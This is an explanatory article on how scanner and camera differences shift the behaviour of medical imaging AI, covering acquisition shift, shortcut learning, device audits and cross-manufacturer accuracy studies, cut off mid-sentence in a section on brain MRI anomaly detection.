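# Imaging AI that depends on the scanner or camera: evidence, corrections and what testing before release can certify

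## How does the equipment leave its mark on an image?

An image model is a program that learns from example pictures to recognize something in new ones, such as a tumor in an X-ray or cancer cells in a slice of tissue. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with labels supplied by people or laboratory tests. The finished model gives each new picture a score. Breast screening services have begun to use such models to help radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and sometimes to replace a human reader.

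The model's input is an image file. The acquisition pipeline is everything between the object and that file: the detector, its settings, any reconstruction of the image from raw measurements, the processing software and the compression. A configuration is one specific combination of device model, software version and settings. Two configurations can produce different pixel values from the same breast. The model's scores can then differ, even though the images may look so alike that a radiologist would not notice the difference.

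Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine because hospitals save images in DICOM, an international standard format whose file header records the device, the software version and many of the settings. Photographs gathered from the web often have no such record.

### One mammogram, from exposure to file

To take a mammogram, a radiographer first presses the breast flat with a paddle. Paddles come in several sizes and shapes, and Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* that a flexible or curved one spreads the tissue differently, which the software later has to correct for. The metal of the X-ray tube's anode, the filter in front of the tube and the voltage across it determine the energies in the beam, and therefore the contrast between tissues.

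A grid that absorbs scattered X-rays usually sits under the breast, with the detector beneath it. Some detectors convert X-rays directly into electric charge. Others first convert them into light with a phosphor. The light spreads a little, so these systems generally resolve fine detail less well, according to *Figure of Image Quality and Information Capacity in Digital Mammography*. The manufacturer decides all of this when designing the machine, and the hospital influences it mostly by choosing which machine to buy.

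A mammography machine's automatic exposure control aims for an adjustable amount of signal at the detector. Raising it increases the dose, which makes the image less noisy but exposes the woman to more radiation. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe who controls this setting in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*. On Siemens machines, a service engineer configures it at the request of the screening unit, which works with its medical physics expert. GE machines have three levels, one of them the default, and the radiographer can pick another for a single exposure.

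The detector's output then goes through two rounds of software. The first compensates for defective detector elements, evens out sensitivity across the surface and sometimes straightens geometric distortions. The result is the "for processing" image, which has little visible contrast and a far wider range of values than a person can distinguish. The second round makes this image readable, producing the "for presentation" image that the radiologist sees. It compresses the range, evens out the difference between the thick part of the breast near the chest wall and the thin outer edge, suppresses noise and sharpens boundaries. *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part II)* lists unsharp masking among the usual methods. The software subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds the difference back, which exaggerates edges.

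This second round of processing can affect how an image is interpreted and measured. A cyst usually has a crisp outline and a tumor a fuzzy or spiky one, and Goldring and colleagues note that sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. In *Mammographic density assessed on paired raw and processed digital images*, trained readers estimated the proportion of dense tissue on raw and processed versions of the same mammograms. Overall, they found more dense tissue on the processed versions, though the size and even the direction of the difference varied from reader to reader.

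The manufacturer writes the processing software and issues its updates. On most systems the hospital can choose among up to six preset appearances. Some vendors instead tune the processing on site, and a supplier may adjust it to local taste. The DICOM standard does not limit these choices much. Its *Information Object Definitions* (2022) requires an X-ray file to carry the label "for processing" or "for presentation", but does not specify the processing behind either label. Manufacturers are meant to record the details in private fields, because detectors and algorithms are too diverse to standardize. Mackenzie and colleagues often found a string of letters and numbers in those fields, with no key.

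Hospitals rarely keep unprocessed images for long, so AI companies build their products on processed ones, which already reflect every earlier imaging choice. Companies can add their own processing step. For example, the commercial system in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* first normalizes the intensity of each image to remove variation among vendors. This addresses differences in brightness scale, but it would not undo a sharpening filter or recover detail hidden by noise.

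### Other kinds of image

An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and measures the signal that comes back. Its settings include the time between pulses, the wait before measurement and the angle through which each pulse tips the magnetization. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* that changing any of these settings alters the contrast between tissues. Fluid can be white under one protocol and black under another. Ordinary MRI values also have no common physical scale.

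CT pixel values are in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. But the scanner computes each slice from X-ray measurements taken at many angles, and the reconstruction method affects sharpness and noise. Slice thickness, pixel size and dose also vary, although Guo and colleagues regard CT settings as much more standardized than those of MRI or plain X-ray. In June 2026, DICOM's *Supplement 252* (2026) gave CT a "for processing" file type like the one mammography already had. Like the mammography type, it does not specify the processing used to produce a display image.

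Before a microscope slide is scanned, laboratory technicians stain the tissue with dyes whose strength and hue vary from place to place. The slide scanner then adds the effects of its lamp, lens, color sensor, focus and compression. Phone cameras probably do the most processing in software. They may merge several exposures, smooth out noise, sharpen, shift the colors and compress the result, and a routine system update can change any of these steps.

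### A definition of acquisition shift

An image *x* depends on the scene *s* in front of the machine and the acquisition pipeline *g*, so x = g(s). The scene has a true label *y*, for instance whether the breast contains cancer. An acquisition shift happens when *g* changes while the scenes stay the same. The distribution of images, P(x), changes, but each scene keeps its true label. Because real detectors are noisy, a more careful version replaces the function with a probability distribution, P(x | s), and defines an acquisition shift as a change in that distribution. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines the term this way, with the patient's unobserved anatomy in place of *s*.

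Researchers distinguish equipment effects from several other changes that can happen without a new machine. In a population shift, the distribution of anatomy changes, for example because the new patients are older. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In an annotation shift, the people who label the images follow different rules. In a manifestation shift, the same disease shows up differently in the body.

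Textbook classifications handle the equipment case less consistently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it as a change in a mapping x = f(z), much as above, and files it under covariate shift, since the inputs change. But many authors reserve "covariate shift" for cases where P(y | x), the chance of disease given the image, stays fixed, and a new pipeline gives no such assurance:

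P(y | x) ∝ Σₛ P(y | s) · P(x | s) · P(s)

An acquisition shift changes only the middle factor, so the left side generally changes too. For example, a patch of a certain brightness might usually be fat under the old software and usually glandular tissue under the new, even though the breasts are the same.

The distinction affects the choice of repair. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, put different imaging equipment in a separate class, where P(x | y) varies. They give an invented example in which a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more influence to training cases that resemble the new data. It barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient.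 The right repair was to calibrate the measurements. The definition also covers a worse case, in which the new configuration is so noisy that tiny calcium specks disappear. The woman's true label is unchanged, but the image may no longer contain the evidence for it, and no correction to the model can recover evidence that is missing from the image.

Equipment changes seldom occur alone. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain-tumor model that is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used on scans from ordinary clinical scanners and patients with a different mix of ages. This combines an acquisition shift with a population shift. Butler and colleagues judge that combined shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) gives a real example from skin imaging. The training data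 came from clinics in the United States and the outside test data from Australia and New Zealand, so the technology, patients, disease rates and season all differed. When so much differs between two collections, it is hard to attribute a drop in accuracy to the camera.

### Measuring what a shift does

A screening model produces a score for each woman, and the service calls back those above a decision threshold. Suppose a round screens 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and a software update raises every score by the same amount while the threshold stays the same.

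| | Women with cancer (10) | Women without cancer (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: flagged | 9 | 99 |
| Before the update: not flagged | 1 | 891 |
| After the update: flagged | 10 | 297 |
| After the update: not flagged | 0 | 693 |

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, rises from 90% to 100%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, falls from 90% to 70%. The service now calls back 307 women instead of 108 and finds one more cancer.

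The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change, because adding a constant to every score keeps the order. It is the probability that the model scores a random woman with cancer above a random woman without, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration does get worse, because the model's predictions would be too high after the update. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about five in every hundred women with a predicted risk of 5% turn out to have cancer.

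In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested their model on real mammograms from scanners that were not represented in its training data. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, held up, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity at its threshold changed substantially. Developers often fix the threshold before deployment, using data they assume will stay representative, but equipment manufacturers' updates are largely outside their control. One such update in Scotland sharply raised the share of women whom a commercial AI product would have recalled.

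### How much real equipment varies

Mackenzie and colleagues wanted to count the mammography configurations in use in the UK. They asked 35 medical physics services for header data from routine images of a phantom, an object made for testing equipment. Twenty-eight replied, with data from January 2023 to February 2024 on 498 mammography systems of seven models.

| Model | Systems | Workstation software versions | Processing versions or settings |
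|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

Model and software version alone make 36 combinations, before counting differences in processing, dose or hardware. Each of the seven Fujifilm machines ran a different software version, and each of the five screening units that owned them had its own processing settings. One center with a Siemens machine appeared to have custom processing, labeled with the center's name. Dose settings on the 75 Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard, with only 25 at the standard and 45 above it. The five below it all used a technique that omits the anti-scatter grid for thinner breasts and compensates in software,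 so dose, hardware and processing differ together on those systems.

The audit was based on the headers of phantom images and did not test any AI models. Some software versions may not change the image, some header fields were missing, and processing can affect a phantom differently from a breast. The table therefore counts configurations that could affect a model, but the audit did not measure how many do. A few of the differences were easy to see. Physicists imaged one phantom twice on the same Fujifilm machine, five months apart and at nearly the same exposure. The second image, taken after an update to the software and processing settings, had visibly higher contrast. Because the phantom and the machine were the same, this is a clear example of a change in *g*.

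Configurations also change over time, and not on all machines at once. One physics department kept 410 phantom images from 26 Hologic machines between 2011 and 2024. At any one time, between two and six software versions were in use across those machines. One version had been in use for ten years and was still running at the end, while others lasted a year or two. The release notes for a single version mention a higher dose for small breasts and optional changes to the breast edge and to the display of implants.

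Training data lag behind the equipment in use, because it takes years to collect images and to learn which women had cancer. Goldring and colleagues examined about 40,000 women's screening records from 2016 to 2022 in OPTIMAM, a large UK image database that researchers use to build and test AI models. About 56% of the imaging studies came from the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic system that is not among the seven machine models Mackenzie and colleagues found in use in 2023 and early 2024.

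## How does a model come to depend on the equipment without anyone noticing?

A model can come to depend on its equipment in two ways. In some training data the machine is correlated with the diagnosis, for example because one hospital scanned most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones. The model can then score well by recognizing the machine. Features like this, which predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, are called shortcuts. In other cases the data contain no such correlation and the model learns real signs of disease, but those signs look different on another machine. Testing on held-out images from the original machines can miss both problems.

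### A shortcut in numbers

Suppose a developer collects images of 200 patients, half of them from each of two devices.

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 75 | 25 |
| Device 2 | 25 | 75 |

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how strongly device and health go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated, 1 when all the sick patients are on device 1 and all the healthy ones on device 2, and −1 when it is the other way around. Here:

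φ = (75 × 75 − 25 × 25) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.5

The rule "device 1 means sick" is right for 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%. At a hospital where the association runs the other way (φ = −0.5), the same rule is right for 25% of patients. Its accuracy is (1 + φ)/2 when the devices have equal numbers of patients and half of all patients are sick. The rule flags every patient in a clinic that owns only device 1 and none in a clinic that owns only device 2.

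Developers usually set aside a random share of the patients for testing. If they hold out 40 of these 200, they can expect about 15 sick and 5 healthy patients from device 1, and the reverse from device 2. The rule scores about 75% again, because random splitting preserves the association. A larger test set would only measure the 75% more precisely. Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, though good practice, does not help either, because both devices still appear on both sides. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) describes drawing training and test images from the same source as a common oversight in work on chest X-rays.

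Breaking the test results down by device would expose the rule. On device 1 it calls every patient sick, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. But this check requires a record of which device produced each image, and both sick and healthy patients on each device. If φ is 1, device 2 has no sick patients, so the rule's sensitivity on that device can't be measured.

Real networks can also combine information about the device with evidence from the tissue. In this example, the odds are 3 to 1 that a patient on device 1 is sick. Suppose the tissue alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that the patient is healthy. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the combined odds are 3 to 2 that the patient is sick. This inference is sound for the 200 patients in the table, so training rewards it. It becomes an error at any hospital where both devices are used on the same mix of patients.

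### Real signs that look different

Now suppose that every training image comes from one machine, so recognizing the machine can't help the model. The model learns that tumors have sharp edges and flags any image with an edge strength above 4. On this machine, healthy tissue typically measures 2 and tumors measure 6. A new machine smooths its images, which halves these numbers to 1 and 3, so the model flags no one. Its AUC is unchanged because tumors still measure higher than healthy tissue, but a noisier machine could make the two overlap and lower the AUC as well.

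Giving each machine the same share of sick patients in the training data removes the shortcut, but does not prepare the model for a machine that was never in the data. The effect of a new machine is hard to isolate by comparing hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one model on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and another on X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The NIH model's AUC was 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. Each model was trained on images from only one of the two hospitals, so neither could have learned to associate one hospital with pneumonia. But the hospitals differed in their patients and labeling methods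 as well as their equipment, and machines within a single hospital can also be linked to disease. To separate these causes, researchers need images of the same people or specimens taken on more than one machine.

### Four scanners of the same model

A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into the body. Tissue absorbs the light and gives off ultrasound, which the scanner turns into an image. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four scanners sold as the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. They measured three in a water bath and had patient images from two, devices 1 and 2. They traced the differences between the scanners to physical parts.

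| Source | Difference |
|---|---|
| Membrane covering the probe | The strength of its signal relative to noise varied between devices |
| Sensors | Thermal noise varied; device 1 had four broken sensors out of 256; on device 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly early |
| Laser | The energy at each wavelength varied |
| Electrical interference | It left ring patterns in images from device 1 but not device 2 |
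| Position of the skin | It appeared about 1.6 mm deeper on device 2, possibly because of how the probes had been filled |

The researchers then tried to correct the images. They realigned the early sensors, filtered out some of the interference, averaged eight successive frames, filled in the broken sensors from their neighbors and shifted the skin to a common depth. They measured the result with a statistic that ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for the strongest possible one. The images' dependence on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189. Their dependence on the patient's health hardly changed, from 0.045 to 0.043, which suggests that the corrections removed little information about disease. Even after correction, the images depended more on the device than on the patient's health.

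A network trained to identify the device from the corrected images reached an AUC of 1.0. From a patch of tissue 3 mm square, about 1% of the image, it still reached 0.98 using several laser wavelengths and 0.74 using only one. The remaining traces of the device were therefore spread through the image, so cropping out the worst artifacts would not have removed them.

The next experiment tested whether a disease classifier would use these traces. The images showed the calves of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, and 142 healthy volunteers. Bender and colleagues selected people from this group to build training sets of 96 people with nine different values of φ. At φ = −0.5, device 1 contributed 36 healthy people and 12 patients, and device 2 contributed 12 healthy people and 36 patients. These are the proportions of the worked example with the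 devices swapped. The test set was 64 other people, with 16 patients and 16 healthy volunteers from each device. The researchers reweighted the test results to show how the classifier would perform at other correlations.

| φ in the test data | AUC of the model trained at φ = −0.5 | AUC of the model trained at φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
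| 1 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

If all of a developer's data had φ = −0.5, testing on a random split would give the results in the second row. The model that relies on the device scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.76, so ordinary model selection would favor it. But it performs worse than the other model when the devices are used on the same mix of patients.

The results for each device show the same pattern. For the model trained at φ = −0.5, specificity was 50 percentage points higher on device 1 than on device 2, and sensitivity was 31 points lower. It predicted "healthy" more often on device 1 and "sick" more often on device 2, matching the imbalance in its training data. For the model trained at φ = 0, the differences were 7 and 13 points, and chance could explain both. These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 50-point difference is 19 to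 75 points, and the interval for the 31-point difference just reaches zero.

At φ = −1 the classifier ignored the disease. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 75% on test data with φ = −0.5 and 25% at φ = 0.5, the same scores that a rule based only on the device would get. Few real datasets are as extreme as φ = −1, but some bias appeared even at φ = −0.25, where device 1 supplied 30 healthy people and 18 patients. Bender and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut because the device was so much easier to recognize than the disease, which even the balanced model detected with an AUC of only 0.77. If the disease were easier to detect or the device's fingerprint were fainter, it might take a stronger correlation to cause the same harm.

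The study has some limits. It does not show how common these correlations are, because the researchers created them on purpose. Devices 1 and 2 were also different versions of the same device model, and only device 2 had the CE mark required for sale in Europe. Each device imaged different people, so some of what identified a device may have come from how operators worked. Training at φ = 0 made the AI model fair between devices 1 and 2, but nobody tested it on patients scanned with devices 3 or 4.

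A correlation like this can arise unintentionally. Hospitals with different scanners often treat different patients, and in a small dataset chance alone can produce an imbalance. Bender and colleagues point out that it can happen even with a single scanner. If a study enrolls its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, a software update or a failing sensor in between would make the two groups' images differ.

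### Earlier cases in X-rays and pathology

Zech and colleagues had found such an imbalance in 2018, in a much larger collection of 158,323 chest X-rays. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image was enough to give an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, no worse than the models trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. Pooling the data had made the model look far better on the combined test images than it was at any single site.

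They also ran an experiment to isolate the effect of prevalence, using 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but this second gap between internal and external results is too large to attribute to chance.

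A separate network could tell which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own, which suggested subtler differences in acquisition, processing or compression. The network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so even within one hospital, a model could have used signs of where an image was taken as a shortcut to predicting pneumonia.

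Some of the same researchers then studied hip fractures. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that deep learning identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00 and detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then compared each fracture image with a non-fracture image from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex made little difference to the fracture AUC (0.76). Adding weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order lowered it to 0.52, close to chance.

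This result does not isolate the scanner, because the last step matched many hospital variables at once. The model was also weak. It learned from only 572 fracture images and used ten summary numbers per image, eight of which tracked the scanner model more closely than they tracked any other recorded variable. When Badgeley and colleagues applied a similar test to another team's fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model had about twice as many training images and used close-ups of the hip joint at much higher resolution. The test was less demanding because there were fewer variables to match, but it suggests that a model given enough detail of the fracture need not depend on clues from the scanner or other hospital variables.

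The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme case. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, which makes φ equal to 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical model. Its 408 positive images came largely from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images came from NIH. They estimated that the model lost half of its performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish images instead did not solve the problem, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region.

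DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their models relied partly on patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. A model that uses such a clue keeps some of its accuracy at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reported that differences in sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection. The same check found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models one year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

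*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined pathology slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with slides from many hospitals. A neural network identified the contributing hospital with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standardizing the colors lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85. Clinical details such as age and tumor stage identified the hospital much less well, with an average AUC of 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain only part of what the network detected. Staining seemed to matter most, although the study did not separate its effect from those of the slide scanner or image compression.

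Howard and colleagues measured how this affected reported accuracy by training models to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumors, splitting the patients in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits them into three groups, trains on two and tests on the third, so slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test data. The stricter method kept each hospital's slides within a single group. Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict under the ordinary method, 51 were predicted less accurately under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. In breast cancer, the AUC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, while predictions of estrogen receptor status, which is related to how the tumor looks, hardly changed. The drops may overstate the role of shortcuts, since the stricter method also tests models on slides from hospitals that weren't in their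 training data.

A follow-up in 2023, *Biased data, biased AI*, used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network trained to classify cancers on images from this archive did so with 86% accuracy.

### Encoding the machine and using it

Such results do not prove that a model relies on the machine. In the usual check, called a probe, researchers freeze the model, take the features it computes from each image, and train a simple classifier to predict the machine from them. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information about the machine. The model may still not use that information in its diagnosis, just as a doctor can notice a patient's accent without letting it affect the diagnosis.

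A successful probe may not show anything about what the model learned. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) examined foundation models for brain MRI, which are large pretrained networks whose features are reused for many tasks. On scans of 546 people from six sites, a probe of one pretrained model scored 0.948 for identifying the site, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe of an untrained copy with random internal numbers scored 0.956, and a probe of the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis made little difference, though unrecorded differences between the sites' patients, such as how much they moved, may have contributed to these scores.

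The photoacoustic classifiers show that a model can encode the device without visibly relying on it. In the classifier trained at φ = 0, the early and middle layers carried more information about the device than about the disease. The disease became more prominent in deeper layers, and the final predictions showed no clear difference between devices. Howard's results also suggest this. Hospitals were easy to identify in every cancer, but some predictions held up at hospitals the model had never seen.

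To show that a model uses the machine's trace, a researcher has to change the trace, keep the medical content the same and see whether the prediction changes. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of test. In one such test, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Since any edit might disturb a model, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which typically had much smaller effects. This is strong evidence that the model used the markers, at least on that pair of images.

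A marker is easy to cut out and paste, but a noise pattern or a sharpening filter runs through the whole image. The most direct test for such patterns is a paired rescan, in which two machines image the same person or specimen. If the score changes more between machines than it does when one machine repeats the scan, the model depends on the acquisition. The test detects this dependence whether the model learned a shortcut or the signs of disease look different on the second machine. To tell these apart, researchers can retrain the model with a different correlation between machine and label while keeping everything else as similar as possible, as Bender and Zech did. If the model's errors follow the correlation, it has learned a shortcut.

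Matching patients in the test set, as Badgeley did, is easier because it needs no new scans or training. But it can only show whether the model depends on the matched variables as a group, and it doesn't control for differences that weren't recorded.

Another option is to edit the features inside the model. Rahbar erased the directions in the features that a simple classifier could use to predict the site and, as a control, erased the same number of random directions. Erasing the site directions did not harm models that predict a single label per scan, but it damaged segmentation, which outlines brain structures. The damage does not prove that segmentation had relied on the site, because the same directions may also carry information about anatomy.

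## How much accuracy is lost when the scanner or camera changes?

Researchers usually estimate how much accuracy is lost on new equipment by sorting an existing collection of images by device, training a model on one group and testing it on the other. This works with public data and needs no new scans. But the two groups contain images of different people, so differences between the people could also cause a drop in accuracy.

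### Seven medical datasets, split by manufacturer

In their 2024 study, Guo and colleagues applied this design to seven public datasets: four of CT scans, two of MRI and one of chest X-rays. They divided each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer. Within each group, they used two-thirds of the patients for training, a sixth for tuning and a sixth for testing. They trained one model per group, tested it on both groups and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. They rescaled the pixel values of all images to a standard range, so simple differences in brightness should have mattered little.

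The AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and about 0.02 for CT. These are the average results for six of the datasets:

| Images and task | Model trained on | AUC, same manufacturer | AUC, other manufacturer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumor | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| | Others | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
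| | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Manufacturer "3" | 0.898 | 0.880 | −0.018 |
| | Manufacturer "5" | 0.917 | 0.801 | −0.116 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 | −0.032 |
| | Others | 0.943 | 0.895 | −0.048 |
| Head and neck CT, tumor | GE | 0.942 | 0.924 | −0.018 |
| | Others | 0.943 | 0.928 | −0.015 |
| Throat CT, HPV infection | GE | 0.749 | 0.751 | +0.002 |
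| | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.738 | +0.013 |

In the seventh dataset, of kidney CT scans, the score of the model trained on other manufacturers' scanners fell from 0.819 to 0.763 on Siemens scans. Overall, 11 of the 14 models did worse on the other manufacturer's images.

The Siemens-trained prostate model did no better than guessing on other manufacturers' scans, and this result accounts for most of the average loss for MRI. The other three MRI models lost an average of 0.034, about half the X-ray figure. The X-ray figure comes from two models trained on images from a single Brazilian hospital. A smaller loss for CT would fit its more standardized settings, but seven datasets are too few to rank the imaging types.

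The results also varied a lot from run to run. The GE-trained breast model lost 0.072 on average, but its standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.085 on GE scans and 0.138 on Siemens scans. In the table, only the Siemens-trained prostate model and the chest model trained on manufacturer "5" had losses larger than both of their standard deviations. An average of ten runs varies less than a single run, but many of the smaller differences could still be noise.

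Some patients are also harder to diagnose than others, whichever machine scans them. One way to allow for this is to compare both models on the same test images. On the non-Siemens prostate scans, the model trained on such scans scored 0.692 and the Siemens-trained model scored 0.505. This difference makes up about 0.19 of the 0.286 drop. The remaining 0.10 is the difference between the two models' scores when each is tested on scans from the manufacturers it was trained on.

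This comparison also shows a loss that does not appear in the table. The Siemens-trained breast model did about equally well on both manufacturers' scans, but its AUC on the GE scans was 0.04 lower than the GE-trained model's. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained on different patients and possibly different numbers of scans. AUC also would not show a change in sensitivity or specificity at a fixed threshold, like the one Roschewitz and colleagues found.

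### Blood cells, brain scans and head CT

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found much larger losses on microscope images of white blood cells. They froze 15 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into numerical features) and trained a simple classifier on each to sort cells into five types. The training images came from the Acevedo collection, made with a CellaVision DM96 imaging system. The test images came from Acevedo and three other collections. Two of those were made with different slide scanners, and the third, Raabin, was made with a smartphone and an Olympus microscope.

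The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1. For each cell type, precision is the share of cells given that label that really are of that type, and recall is the share of cells of that type that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The best possible score is 1. These are the results for six of the encoders:

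| Encoder | Developed for | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-B/16 | General images | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

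All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34–72% on the other collections, though a few individual results fall outside that range. The Acevedo scores also predicted poorly which encoder would stay accurate on other collections. DinoBloom-L scored highest on Acevedo but came tenth on MLL23. A related encoder confused the two most common kinds of white blood cell on MLL23, labeling 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly.

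The classifiers also remained confident when they were wrong. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points on Acevedo and 35 points on the other collections.

To see how much of the loss came from traces of the scanner, the researchers found the three directions in feature space along which the four collections differed most on average. They removed these directions from the features, retrained the classifier on Acevedo and tested it again. Macro-F1 on the other collections rose by an average of 0.063, with no loss on Acevedo. This recovered roughly an eighth of the average gap between Acevedo and the other collections, which was about 0.5. The gain was as high as 0.145 for one general encoder but only 0.01 to 0.05 for the DinoBloom family. Most of the loss therefore does not come from a simple offset between collections that three directions can capture.

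The loss cannot be attributed entirely to the scanners, because each collection also had its own laboratory, staining and preparation. The near-perfect Acevedo scores may also be inflated, because the researchers split that collection by image rather than by patient, so cells from one person could appear in both the training and test data.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six anomaly detection methods on MRI scans of about 3,000 healthy people from six scanners. These methods learn what a normal brain looks like and mark whatever differs from it. The researchers then tested them on scans of people who had had strokes, 262 from scanners that were also in the training data and 227 from scanners that were not. To compare patients with similar amounts of damage, they sorted the scans into four bands by the total size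 of the damaged area.

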